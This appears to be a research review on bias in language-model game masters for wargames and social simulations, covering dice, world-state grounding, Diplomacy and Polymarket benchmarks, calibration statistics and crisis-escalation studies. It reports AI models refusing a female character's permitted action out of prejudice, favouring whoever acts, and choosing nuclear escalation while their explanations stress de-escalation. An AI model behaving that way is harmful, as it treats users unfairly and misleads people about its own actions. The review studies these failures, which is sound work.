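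The problem remains when the random choice is part of a writing task, as it is for a game master. In the same study, each model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions and was told to place the correct answer at random among four positions. GPT-4o put it second 46.8% of the time and last 5.5%. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models gave nearly fair coin tosses when prompted in one language and almost always the same side in another. A random number generator avoids both problems and needs almost no computing power.

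The die has to be fine enough to represent the odds, though. A 20-sided die works in steps of 5 percentage points, so it can't represent a 3% monthly chance of a clash. The cards that some wargamers use for estimating odds are coarser still, and Epstein notes that they run from 10% to 90%. Using the 10% card in place of the true 3% would raise the chance of at least one clash in ten months from 26% to 65%, and the extra clashes would come from the cards rather than from a narrative prior.

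Setting the odds is harder. The nearest parallel is *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), a system that builds simulators for fields such as healthcare and logistics. A language model proposes the parts of the simulator and how they connect, for example patient arrivals, beds and discharges in a hospital. Code then adjusts the numbers to bring the simulator's output closer to real data. If the fit is still poor, the model receives a written summary of the errors and proposes a better structure. Holt and colleagues estimate the numbers from data because language models are often unreliable at precise estimates. Fine-tuning a model on historical records is another way to bring in real frequencies.

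Hospitals have records of their patients, but, as Downes-Martin complained, many of the crises that people want to simulate have no close precedent. A designer might use all border disputes since 1945, or only those between nuclear powers, and get very different odds of a clash. One sensible response is to run the simulation several times with different odds, such as 1%, 3% and 10%. If the policy advice is the same each time, the choice of past disputes matters less. If it changes, the advice depends on a number that nobody knows, and it is better to find that out than to leave the assumption hidden in a model's narrative.

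A designer may also want the game master to adjust the odds to the details of the case, as in semi-rigid adjudication. The limits on these adjustments need to suit rare events. Letting the game master add up to 15 percentage points makes a modest difference to an even contest, but it could raise a 3% chance of a clash to 18%. Limiting the ratio by which the odds can change would work better. If the game master may at most double or halve the odds of a clash, that 3% chance stays between about 1.5% and 5.8%.

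### How the bias gets back in

A fair die determines which of the listed outcomes occurs. But the game master may still decide which outcomes to list, whether to roll at all, and how to describe the result, and the same priors can influence each of these decisions.

The list of outcomes may be the easiest place for the bias toward drama to return. If the game master leaves out "no change" because it seems dull, the remaining odds must be scaled up to total 100%, which gives a settlement a 70% chance that month and a clash a 30% chance. Splitting an outcome into several entries can also make it too likely. If a skirmish, an ambush and an exchange of artillery fire are listed separately, and each gets the 3% that belongs to clashes as a whole, a clash becomes three times too likely, although each entry looks reasonable by itself.

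Good data can't fix a game master's list that leaves out a possible outcome, because the missing outcome has no probability to correct. Holt and colleagues make a related point about G-Sim, whose uncertainty estimates apply only to the structure the model proposed. If that structure is wrong, the numbers can fit the data and still understate how uncertain the results are.

Dice also cannot correct bias in the decision to roll. The models in the Call of Cthulhu test waived more than 9% of the rolls that the rules required. *CriticaLLM*, which settles combat actions with a 20-sided die, shows that the bias at this stage can also be ordinary prejudice. When a female character tried to leave her group and explore, the model that checks actions refused because she was a girl, but it allowed a male character to do the same. The refusal came before any roll, so a log of the dice would not show it.

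Timing can cause the same kind of error. If a clash has a 3% chance of happening each month, but the game master finds the border tense and calls for a roll at those odds every week, the monthly chance rises to about 11%. A designer can prevent this by fixing in advance when rolls happen and what period the odds cover.

Bias can also enter when the model describes the result of a roll. A roll of "no change" could become a month in which nothing happens, or one in which no shots are fired but both armies call up reserves and a minister resigns. The second description is consistent with the roll but adds two events that nobody rolled for. If the call-up enters the game's memory, it may make a clash more likely in later rulings. An agreeable game master could instead make peace more likely by describing a failed peace offer as a promising first contact. CriticaLLM is exposed to this problem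 because the model also writes a short summary of each description, which goes into later prompts.

One defence is to store only the outcome chosen by die roll and keep the prose out of later rulings, but this loses details that players may reasonably want to use. If the game master mentions a bridge and a player decides to blow it up the next day, the bridge has to be in the records.

### Checking the story against stored facts

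Some designers address the bias by having code keep the official version of the world. Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *PAYADOR*, argue that language models tend to satisfy a player's expectations, even when that means changing the world without good reason. In their example from AI Dungeon, a commercial text adventure, a player with a pistol and a police badge reached for a bazooka, and the game replied that there wasn't one. The player then claimed to take it from the right pocket of the bag, and the game supplied it.

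PAYADOR stores the items, places and characters of the world as data. A language model reads this data along with the player's action and predicts what should change, and code applies the changes if they are possible. In one test, a player with no bazooka tried to put one on the floor. The model, a version of Gemini, predicted that the bazooka was now in the hall. The code found no bazooka in the player's inventory and left the world as it was, but the player's screen still read "Bazooka falls on the floor". The next prompt came from the stored data, so the mistake could not spread, but the player had been told something false.

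*World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, a later study by Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, tested an improved version with eight players, who each tried two short scenarios using Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3 70B. The only changes the model could propose were moving an item, opening a blocked place, or moving the player. All eight players finished both scenarios, and some found solutions the designers hadn't planned, such as climbing through a window to avoid a locked door.

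One scenario required the player to solve a riddle to open a prison cell. In two of the eight games, the model accepted a wrong answer and opened the cell, although the right answer was in its prompt. The code could carry out the change correctly, but it could not detect that the model had misjudged the answer. Other errors went against the players, as when the code failed to move a turtle because the model used its pet name, which matched no item. The study was small. Its models are also old, so current systems would probably make fewer such mistakes.

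In a social simulation, a grounded variable would likewise stop a player from paying a bribe with money they don't have, but it would do little about ferrymen who accept bribes too often. Most of the bias described in the earlier sections concerns how often possible events happen.

### Leaving the large decisions to people

Another option is to let people make the rulings that matter most. The US Army War College did this in Pacific Strategy, a teaching wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to War Room, student teams submitted written plans, and the faculty discussed the main results and used a language model to fill in the details. When the plans led to large-scale combat, the faculty decided the outcome and the model wrote the damage assessments. One turn's assessment described a failed landing in southern Taiwan in which two amphibious brigades lost about 70% of their strength.

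The faculty corrected the model's inventions and reviewed every report before the students received it. This protected the large outcomes from the model's priors, but the model still had some influence because it compared the two sides' plans and recommended an outcome. In this first trial, nobody gave it criteria. It judged the plans on risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and their use of allies. The instructors noticed that these criteria largely matched the college's curriculum, which was in the material they had uploaded. A model that rules this way could reward students for following the course, whether or not their plans would work in a real war.

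Human officials also have priors, and they sometimes bend results on purpose. The faculty adjusted some outcomes so that students would face particular problems, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is reasonable when the aim is to teach, but it would be fudging in a simulation meant to forecast.

Other wargamers have given the model even less to decide. The US Naval War College's Global 21 game had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that conventional simulation software helped human officials decide which ships each side could find and track, while language models helped to analyse the game's data. This arrangement needed more computing equipment, specialists and space. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a practitioner's article, suggests a cheaper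 arrangement in which AI drafts the rulings and a person decides.

That works for a game with a few large turns a day. A social simulation with a thousand players could produce tens of thousands of rulings overnight, and nobody would read them all. A person could instead review a random sample and, when a conclusion depends on only a few rulings, read all of those. Checking Epstein's finding about the next generation of agents would mean reading 15 rulings.

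## How game masters' rulings compare with rules engines and real records

Reading a sample of rulings helps only if the reader knows what should have happened, and in most social simulations nobody does. Board games are an exception, because a rules engine can compute the correct result of any legal set of moves. Markets and apps that log everything are a partial exception, because their records show what people did but not what would have happened if they had acted differently.

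Ni and colleagues, in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models on the board game Diplomacy and the betting site Polymarket. They call the models "world models", but the models do a game master's job: they read what people attempt and write the next state of the world. This is the closest thing so far to a ground-truth test of game masters.

### Diplomacy with all the orders known

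In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and all the orders take effect together, so many collide and fail. Ni and colleagues reran 33,279 recorded games, all played without negotiation, through a rules engine. The engine reproduced 99.7% of them exactly, and they kept only those games, so they could trust it even on moves nobody had made.

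The model has two tasks. In the first, it receives the board and every player's orders, much as Snow Globe's game master receives all the leaders' plans. In the second, it receives only one player's orders and must predict what the other six will do. The second task is closer to the job of a game master that receives a single attempted action and must supply everyone else's reaction.

The table shows how often each method got the entire next board right. The simple rule "Every order succeeds" carries out all visible orders and leaves the other units where they are.

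| Method | All orders known | Movement phases only | Other phases only | One player's orders known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 10.1% | 71.4% | 7.5% |
| Every order succeeds | 51.1% | 4.8% | 98.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 65.1% | 30.8% | 100% | 20.8% |

A game master that never refused an order would follow the rule in the second row. The rule beats GPT-6-Sol overall because almost every order works in the phases between movements, when players withdraw beaten units or add new ones. In the movement phases, where orders conflict, GPT-6-Sol is right twice as often as the rule. It therefore refuses some orders correctly, which an extreme agreeableness prior would prevent.

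GPT-6-Sol's errors in the easy phases look like incompetence. When Ni and colleagues added the three previous phases to the prompt, its score in those phases rose from 71.4% to 88.3%, and its overall score rose to 53.3%. Examples of earlier boards would help a model that had misunderstood the rules or the notation, but they wouldn't obviously reduce a bias toward dramatic outcomes. The test was also difficult because the model had no map and ran at low reasoning effort. Training on records removes most of the errors. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on 320,000 examples instead of 20,000 got 93.8% of the boards right.

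Scoring whole boards makes small errors look large. With credit for each correctly placed unit, GPT-6-Sol scored 96.3% and the simple rule 92.1%. A model with 96.3% accuracy per unit and independent errors would get a board of 24 units entirely right only about 40% of the time.

The strict score may be more relevant for a long simulation, though, because later rulings build on earlier mistakes. Ni and colleagues had the models predict five steps in a row. GPT-6-Sol's fifth board was exactly right in 57.2% of runs when it received the true board before each step, but in only 0.2% when it had to continue from its own predictions.

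These scores don't show whether the errors favor one outcome, because exact matching treats a board with too many successful attacks the same as one with too few. Two further experiments come closer to revealing such a bias.

### Changes that make no difference

Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders and compared the model's new prediction with its original one. Some replacements don't change the next board. For example, an army that attacks a province it can't take ends the turn in the same place as if it had stayed put.

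When the prompt included everyone's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted a change in 83.3% of the cases where there was none. It missed a real change in only 0.3% of cases. Across the whole test, it predicted an average of 7.6 changes to units and supply centres, while the true average was 3.9.

The false changes fell to 40.4% when the model saw only one player's orders, and the average number of predicted changes was then correct. This seems to count against a narrative prior, which could otherwise explain the false changes because decisions in stories usually have consequences. Such a prior should have led the model to invent more consequences when it had more freedom.

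Noise probably explains much of the result. When Ni and colleagues repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, GPT-6-Sol gave the same answer every time in only 3 of 17 groups. A model whose answers vary on identical prompts will also seem to react to an order that doesn't matter. Its answers varied in the other 14 groups, or 82%, which is very close to 83.3%. The match may be partly luck, because there were only 17 groups and a group with many repetitions has more chances to disagree. Still, the 83.3% figure is weak evidence of a bias toward drama until somebody subtracts the noise.

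### Plans that succeed until the rivals move

The other experiment tested whether a plan that works inside the model also works in the real game. Starting from 500 positions, DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, chose the orders for one country. A plan succeeded if the country had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as it had at the start.

DipNet first played the ten phases while the language model produced each new board. Ni and colleagues then replayed the same country's orders in the rules engine, against opponents that responded to the true board. For comparison, DipNet succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played in the engine from the start.

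| Game master | Orders it saw | Success inside the model | Same plan in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | Everybody's | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | One player's | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Everybody's | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | One player's | 82.8% | 42.2% |

When GPT-6-Sol didn't know the rivals' orders, plans succeeded more than twice as often in its imagined games as in the engine. The missing orders explain this optimism better than an agreeableness prior, the tendency to favour whoever is acting that the Call of Cthulhu test suggested. GPT-6-Sol showed no such optimism when it knew all the orders, although counting impossible boards as failures could hide a little of it. The fine-tuned model, which had learned from thousands of real outcomes, was just as optimistic when the rivals' orders were missing.

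GPT-6-Sol was bad at predicting rivals' moves. When asked to write out the other players' orders, it got 20.7% right, slightly fewer than always picking each unit's most common order would get, while DipNet got 45.9%.

Better guesses would not entirely remove the problem, because a game master that always writes the most likely board will leave out most attacks. Say a country has five neighbours, each with an independent 20% chance of attacking it this turn. The most likely board has no attacks, but at least one attack happens 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). This is another case of the plausibility prior, because the game master gives its best guess where the simulation needs a random draw. The effect helps the player as much as deliberate favouritism would.

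Dividing up the task helps somewhat. The share of boards GPT-6-Sol got right rose from 7.5% to 11.9% when it first wrote down the rivals' orders, and to 17.1% when the engine then worked out the result of those orders.

The optimism does more harm when a player searches for the best plan. In another test, a small fine-tuned model that didn't see the rivals' orders predicted the gain from each of up to 32 sets of orders, and the player chose the set with the highest prediction. Considering more sets raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain. Anyone who tries many policies in a simulation and keeps the one that scores best runs the same risk, since it may be the policy the game master overrates most.

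### A market that is too quiet

Polymarket's prices show how likely bettors think an event is. Ni and colleagues used the records of 4,176 markets and asked the models to predict whether a price would fall, rise or stay exactly the same over the next hour. GPT-6-Sol was right 54.6% of the time when it saw every trader's orders and 48.5% when it saw one trader's. A small fine-tuned model scored 66.1% and 59.9%, respectively.

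The models without fine-tuning overestimated the chance that a price would not change, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. In 24-hour forecasts, GPT-6-Luna predicted no change in 45.4% of cases even with all the orders in its prompt, while only 3.6% of the prices stayed the same.

This is the opposite of a lean toward drama. The plausibility prior fits best, because "nothing much happened" sounds typical for a day in a betting market. But some of the error may come from the question, which counted a price as changed if it moved by a tenth of a cent. A model might well consider that no change.

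The same models exaggerated how much the trader in the prompt affected the price. Ni and colleagues reversed that trader's orders, so that buying became selling, and measured how far the predicted price moved. GPT-6-Sol's predictions moved almost three times as far as past trades of that size would suggest. The comparison is rough because the records show how prices usually moved after such trades, not how much of that movement the trades caused.

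Together with the Diplomacy plans, this suggests that a game master's world stays still until the player acts, though the test with replaced orders doesn't fit that pattern. In that test, GPT-6-Sol predicted the right average number of changes when it saw only one player's orders.

Comparison with records of app users shows a different error, which *OmniSimulator* (2026) calls "overestimation bias". Models that play users of video and shopping services respond positively far more often than real users do, for example to videos, live streams and advertisements. The paper reports that training a small model on users' behaviour greatly reduced the error. This looks like an agreeableness prior, but the models were acting as players, not game masters. A game master that decides how the public reacts to a campaign might make the same mistake, even in a simulated world where prices hardly move.

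### What simpler worlds reveal

Software tools are simpler than markets, and errors there are easier to identify. The seven models in *EnvSimBench* handled failing actions correctly, but Liu and colleagues also tested 300 actions that should change the stored data. The models produced the correct new state in only 10 to 23% of these cases, even with the tool's code in the prompt.

The models were much less accurate when an action should change more items. They were right 36 to 72% of the time for actions that should change one item, but none exceeded 4% for actions that should change five. Many answers to the larger cases listed no changes, and the models often overlooked side effects. Some values, such as the time on the computer's clock, were impossible to predict without running the code, and the main test didn't let the models reason at length before answering.

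Most of these errors come from incompetence, but a researcher who checked only a simulation's narration would miss them. When an action should have changed at least three items and the model got the state wrong, four of the models still gave the user exactly the right message in 50 to 64% of cases. In a wargame, a comparable error would be announcing that a supply convoy has arrived while the depot's records still show it empty.

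The clearest example of bias comes from an even simpler world. In *Foundation Models as World Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) had older models act as game master for a character walking around a grid. GPT-4 got 96 to 100% of the moves right on a five-by-five grid, depending on the prompt, but had much more trouble with chance. The researchers asked for a 1 or a 0 with stated probabilities, repeating the request 1,000 times for each pair of probabilities. The last column shows what squaring the odds would give.

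| Requested share of 1s | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Odds squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 75% | 69% |
| 70% | 91% | 86% | 84% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% | 94% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% | 99% |

Both models chose the likelier answer too often in every test, as the plausibility prior predicts, and GPT-4's figures are not far from the squared odds. An event that should have happened 10% of the time happened only 3% of the time. The tests ran at a temperature of 1.8, which normally makes a model's choices more even, so this bias would probably have been stronger at ordinary settings.

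Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, which included GPT-5.2, the best model matched 40% of the requested distributions when it wrote all its draws in one list, and the median model matched 7%.

Researchers can also test a game master by comparing it with a different kind of simulator. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) simulates the same small economy in two ways. In the Concordia version, six characters gathered wood, stone and iron, built houses, and traded houses or building skills, while a game master set their taxes. The other version used reinforcement learning, in which simple agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

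The type of government that did best differed between the two versions. The learning agents built the most houses relative to their trading when they voted and the government carried out the result. In Concordia, the result depended on the goal given to the game master. The characters seemed to build most when the government made the decisions itself if the goal was equality, and under a libertarian system if it was productivity.

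The Concordia results match familiar political stereotypes, as a plausibility prior would produce. But Dizaji ran each setting once and noted one hallucination, so chance could easily explain the pattern. The learning agents' economy is also invented, so their results can't be treated as correct answers or used to determine which simulator is biased when the two disagree.

### Replaying the same cases

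A good test of a game master's bias starts with a fixed set of cases, like the logged actions that Epstein used. If researchers replay whole games instead, one changed ruling alters everything after it, and they can no longer separate later differences caused by the game master from those caused by the new situation.

Epstein's replays were not completely fixed. Each model also saw its own earlier rulings from the same game, so an odd ruling could influence the next one. Giving every model the original history would prevent this. Some complete games are still necessary, because fixed cases can't show a bias that grows from turn to turn.

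When the cases are real, the model may have learned their outcomes in training. GPT-6-Sol reported knowing the outcomes of 68.1% of the resolved markets in Ni and colleagues' main test, and it was nearly always right about those. It reported knowing none in a later set. Its one-hour predictions were no worse on the later set, so memorization doesn't seem to have improved them in the main test. Memorization could help a great deal with a case like the Cuban missile crisis, so researchers should use events from after the model's training where possible.

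A researcher can test for a narrative prior by changing the genre but not the facts. For example, the same border standoff could appear in a foreign ministry briefing, a chapter of a thriller and a gentle comedy. If the thriller version has more clashes, the genre caused the difference.

The Call of Cthulhu test comes close to this. Chen and colleagues gave the game masters cases from four settings, including a 1920s city and ancient China, and found that the setting had only a modest effect. However, each setting had its own cases, so the facts changed along with the setting, and all four settings belonged to the same horror game.

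### Swapping the sides

To look for favouritism, the researcher can exchange the two countries' names, or put the same question the other way round. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did the latter with 16 models acting as judges. They asked for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their score is the difference:

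score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Fourteen models had a positive average score, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and two Anthropic models had a negative one. The score measures whether a model overrates the outcome that the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism, but a model scores +20 whether it answers 70 for success and 50 for failure or the reverse. The score is still useful for studying game masters, because they usually rule on an outcome that a player has just proposed.

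The error disappeared when the description included the true odds, because the models repeated them. This supports giving a game master base rates, at least if it then has to state the odds and not just tell a story. After post-training, the score rose in all four Llama models and fell in all five Qwen models.

Swapping the question can't separate a preference for peace from a preference for whoever is acting. For that, a researcher needs a mix of peace attempts and attacks, as in the proposed test of post-training, and a trusted success rate for each. Let a be the advantage the game master gives to any player who acts, and h the extra advantage it gives to harmony, both in percentage points. Then:

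excess success of peace attempts = a + h

excess success of attacks = a − h

If peace attempts succeed 12 points too often and attacks 4 points too often, a is 8 and h is 4, so the game master mainly favours whoever acts. If attacks instead succeed 4 points too rarely, a is 4 and h is 8, so it mainly favours harmony. Peace attempts alone can't distinguish the two cases, because they succeed 12 points too often in both.

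### Scoring the odds

A game master is well calibrated if the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If a game master doesn't state a chance, researchers can repeat the ruling many times and use the share of rulings in which the event happens.

Expected calibration error is a common measure. Researchers group cases with similar predicted chances, find the gap between the average prediction and the real frequency in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring whether the predictions were too high or too low. The result therefore doesn't show whether a game master consistently errs in one direction. A game master that always makes war 5 percentage points too likely has the same error as one that makes it 5 points too likely in half the groups and 5 points too unlikely in the other half.

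A game master's error is best reported with its sign, and separately for success, conflict and agreement. If 3 out of 100 real standoffs led to a clash, and a game master produces clashes in 24% of its rulings on them, its signed error is +21 percentage points. With 3 clashes in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%, still far below 24%.

Counting how often single rulings match the record is a worse measure because it favors picking the most likely outcome over sampling outcomes realistically, as the World Cup predictions showed. The Diplomacy task with hidden orders has the same problem, so the 7.5% score is not enough to show that GPT-6-Sol was a poor simulator. The failed plans are much better evidence of that.

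### Subtracting the noise

A comparison between two versions of a case also has to allow for the noise floor, as Epstein's comparisons did. Subtracting it has a surprising effect when the game master draws the outcomes itself. Let p₁ be the chance of a clash in the briefing and p₂ the chance in the thriller. The share of pairs that differ across the two versions, minus the average share that differ when the same version runs twice, is:

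[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] = (p₁ − p₂)²

If the thriller raises the chance of a clash from 5% to 10%, two rulings on different versions differ 14% of the time, and two rulings on the same version differ 13.75% of the time on average. Subtracting this noise leaves only 0.25 percentage points, even though the genre doubled the clash rate. Comparing the clash rates directly shows the effect much more clearly.

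Using shared dice, as in Epstein's replays, avoids this problem because the outcomes then differ in 5% of cases, which is the full gap between the odds. If the game master states its odds, the researcher can also compare the odds directly, which takes far fewer runs.

### How many runs a test needs

For a game master that only narrates, the standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning each version of the test:

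n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For conflict rates of 5% and 10%, the result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per arm. Snow Globe had 20 games per pairing, and with that many games, a game master with a 10% rate of war would produce no wars in about one test out of eight.

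| Rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 3% and 24% | about 40 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 3% and 6% | about 750 |

The runs should also cover many different cases. Running one standoff 430 times measures the game master's bias in that standoff, but the result may not apply to a trade dispute.

Moderate biases are worth this effort because they compound. Suppose a coup depends on five steps, each of which must succeed in turn: recruiting a general, keeping the plan secret, seizing the radio station, arresting the president and winning over the police. If each step has a 60% chance, the coup succeeds 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the game master gives each step a 70% chance, it succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵), more than twice as often. With ten steps, it would succeed almost five times as often.

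The bias is easier to detect in rulings on single steps than in the outcomes of complete coup plans. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% on single steps would take about 350 rulings per arm. Distinguishing 8% from 17% on complete plans would take about 200 plans per arm, or around 500 rulings even if each plan stops at its first failure.

These figures assume that each step is independent of the last, which may not be true of a game master with a memory. After four successes, it might introduce a setback for the sake of the story, or it might continue the winning streak. A researcher could test this by having it rule on the fifth step twice, once with the four successes in its memory and once with a neutral summary that leaves the plotters in the same position.

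## Whether the bias pushes simulated conflicts towards war or peace

A simulated crisis can lead to war because the players choose force, or because the game master makes force work too well, adds provocations that nobody ordered, or lets attempts at peace fail. The dramatic and agreeable views are claims about the game master, but nearly all the evidence from simulated crises is about the players.

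A simplified version of the formula for war in Snow Globe separates the two. Let f be the chance that a player orders an attack in a given month, s the chance that the game master turns an ordered attack into a war, and g the chance that it starts a war nobody ordered. Then:

chance of war = f × s + (1 − f) × g

With invented values of 10% for f, 90% for s and 2% for g, the chance of war is about 11%. If a more provocative game master raises g to 10%, the chance of war rises to 18%. When players order attacks only 1% of the time, the same change in g raises the chance of war from about 3% to 11%. A provocative game master therefore increases the chance of war by the largest proportion in simulations whose players want peace, and those simulations are also the best place to look for this kind of game master.

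The formula does not account for the possibility that the game master's rulings influence how much force players choose. Players read these rulings, so an attack that succeeds one month may encourage another the next.

### Eight nations and one game master

Much of the worry about warlike models began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The models it tested are long out of date, but later studies have reused its design.

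Eight invented nations, named after colours and loosely based on real countries, interact for 14 simulated days. Each day, one language model chooses actions for all eight from a list of 27, which runs from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack. Code then changes figures such as military capacity and GDP by fixed amounts. A separate language model, which the researchers call the "world model", writes a short account of the consequences for the players to read the next day. It is a game master with narrow powers, because it can't alter the figures but can describe how other countries reacted or whether tensions rose.

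Rivera and colleagues scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. The table shows the neutral scenario, which starts without an attack. The first column of figures gives the average daily score per nation.

| Model playing the nations | Escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
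|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.65% | 7.08% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.58% | 0.20% |

A model can score high without going to war. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, partly because it took about three times as many actions. The score also depends only on what players order, so an invasion counts the same whether it succeeds or fails.

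GPT-4-Base, which had no post-training, chose nuclear weapons more than thirty times as often as any of the other models. This fits the idea that post-training makes models less aggressive, at least when they act as players.

Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 at temperature zero as the game master in every simulation, whichever model was playing. They chose it to save money and wrote that they did not expect the choice to affect the results much. They may be right, but they did not test any other game master.

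Because the game master was kept constant, the differences between the models in the table must come from the players, or from how they respond to the same kind of summary. In the neutral scenario, the players choose their first actions before the game master has written anything, and every model's average score was already above zero on that first day. So at least some of the escalation came from the players and their instructions, which describe several of the nations as hostile to each other. GPT-3.5's score then rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the simulation, and the game master could have contributed to that rise.

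The game master's prompt gave it some encouragement, telling it to "embrace your creativity" and to present its predictions as if they had happened. The prompt's list of actions was also uneven. In it, an invasion "causes severe damage" to its target, while peace negotiations may de-escalate a conflict "but can also be ignored".

The published sample of the game master's writing is tame, though. The summaries mostly repeat the orders, with no ambushes or riots. They are odd mainly in how easily proposals succeed. On the first day, Orange orders an alliance with Yellow, and the game master reports that the two have formed one, although Yellow ordered nothing of the kind. Red orders the opening of peace talks with Pink, and the game master reports that both sides have started them. This resembles the leniency seen in the Call of Cthulhu test towards whoever is acting, but a few paragraphs from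 one simulation are only weak evidence.

Rivera and colleagues suggest that the players escalated because scholars of international relations write more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate, but say this still needs testing. If it is true, a game master trained on the same writing could share the problem.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) kept the basic setup, with six nations, 30 actions and a world model that summarises each turn. It compared three models as players across 90 simulations.

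### Models against human experts

Whether a player is too warlike depends on what people would do in its place. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts, who played in 21 teams.

The teams advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set the rules for opening fire, including whether to use a new automated weapon. In the second move, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they recommended a response. The events were scripted, so the misfire happened whatever a team had advised. This meant no game master could distort the comparison, but the study also provides no evidence about game masters.

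GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second.

The result also depended on how the researchers asked. When a model first wrote out a discussion between the advisers, its choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts'. So a model asked directly for a decision was less aggressive than the experts, at least by the study's broad measure, which counts gathering intelligence and increasing weapons production as aggressive.

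The discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the options. This is direct evidence that a model can write a pleasant meeting that ends in a forceful decision.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found a similar split between actions and explanations in newer models. Most escalated between the first and second rounds of a geopolitical simulation, much as human participants did, while their explanations continued to stress cooperation and de-escalation. Measuring only the tone of those explanations would have missed the escalation.

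Lamparth and colleagues also described all the advisers on a team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths. Neither label made a statistically significant difference. In Snow Globe, by contrast, wars were far more common between two hawks than between two doves. The systems differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that Snow Globe's personas told leaders what to do about war, while the labels only described the advisers' characters.

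### Calming the players

If players escalate because of a fixed disposition, small changes to a prompt shouldn't matter much. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this with a version of Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario. A small model, Mistral-7B, played the nations, and a language model again updated the state of the world each day. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

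| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Planning that balances goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Planning about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The changes were made to the players' prompts, so this is evidence about the first route. Adding a couple of sentences removed more than half of the escalation, and with the de-escalation prompt no player used nuclear weapons. But the players still escalated over time. On the last day the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 11.1 without it.

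Violent escalation fell by more than 80% in Elbaum and Panter's study, and they conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. The result is reassuring for a model that advises officials but harder to interpret for a simulation, because the study has no human comparison and a calmer world may be less realistic. A player asked to think about de-escalation can be expected to do more of it, and low temperature makes rare actions rarer, so the drop might reflect better judgment or only the loss of unusual events.

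The language and wording of a prompt can also have large effects. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

The structure of the game matters at least as much. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 80 games under each of four conditions. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, in 81.3% of games with more players, and in 42.5% of games where players could communicate. When players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Game theorists would expect something like this, since players have no reason to protect a relationship in the last round, which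 weakens cooperation in earlier rounds.

### Rules that reward escalation

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming figures. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No player ever chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions.

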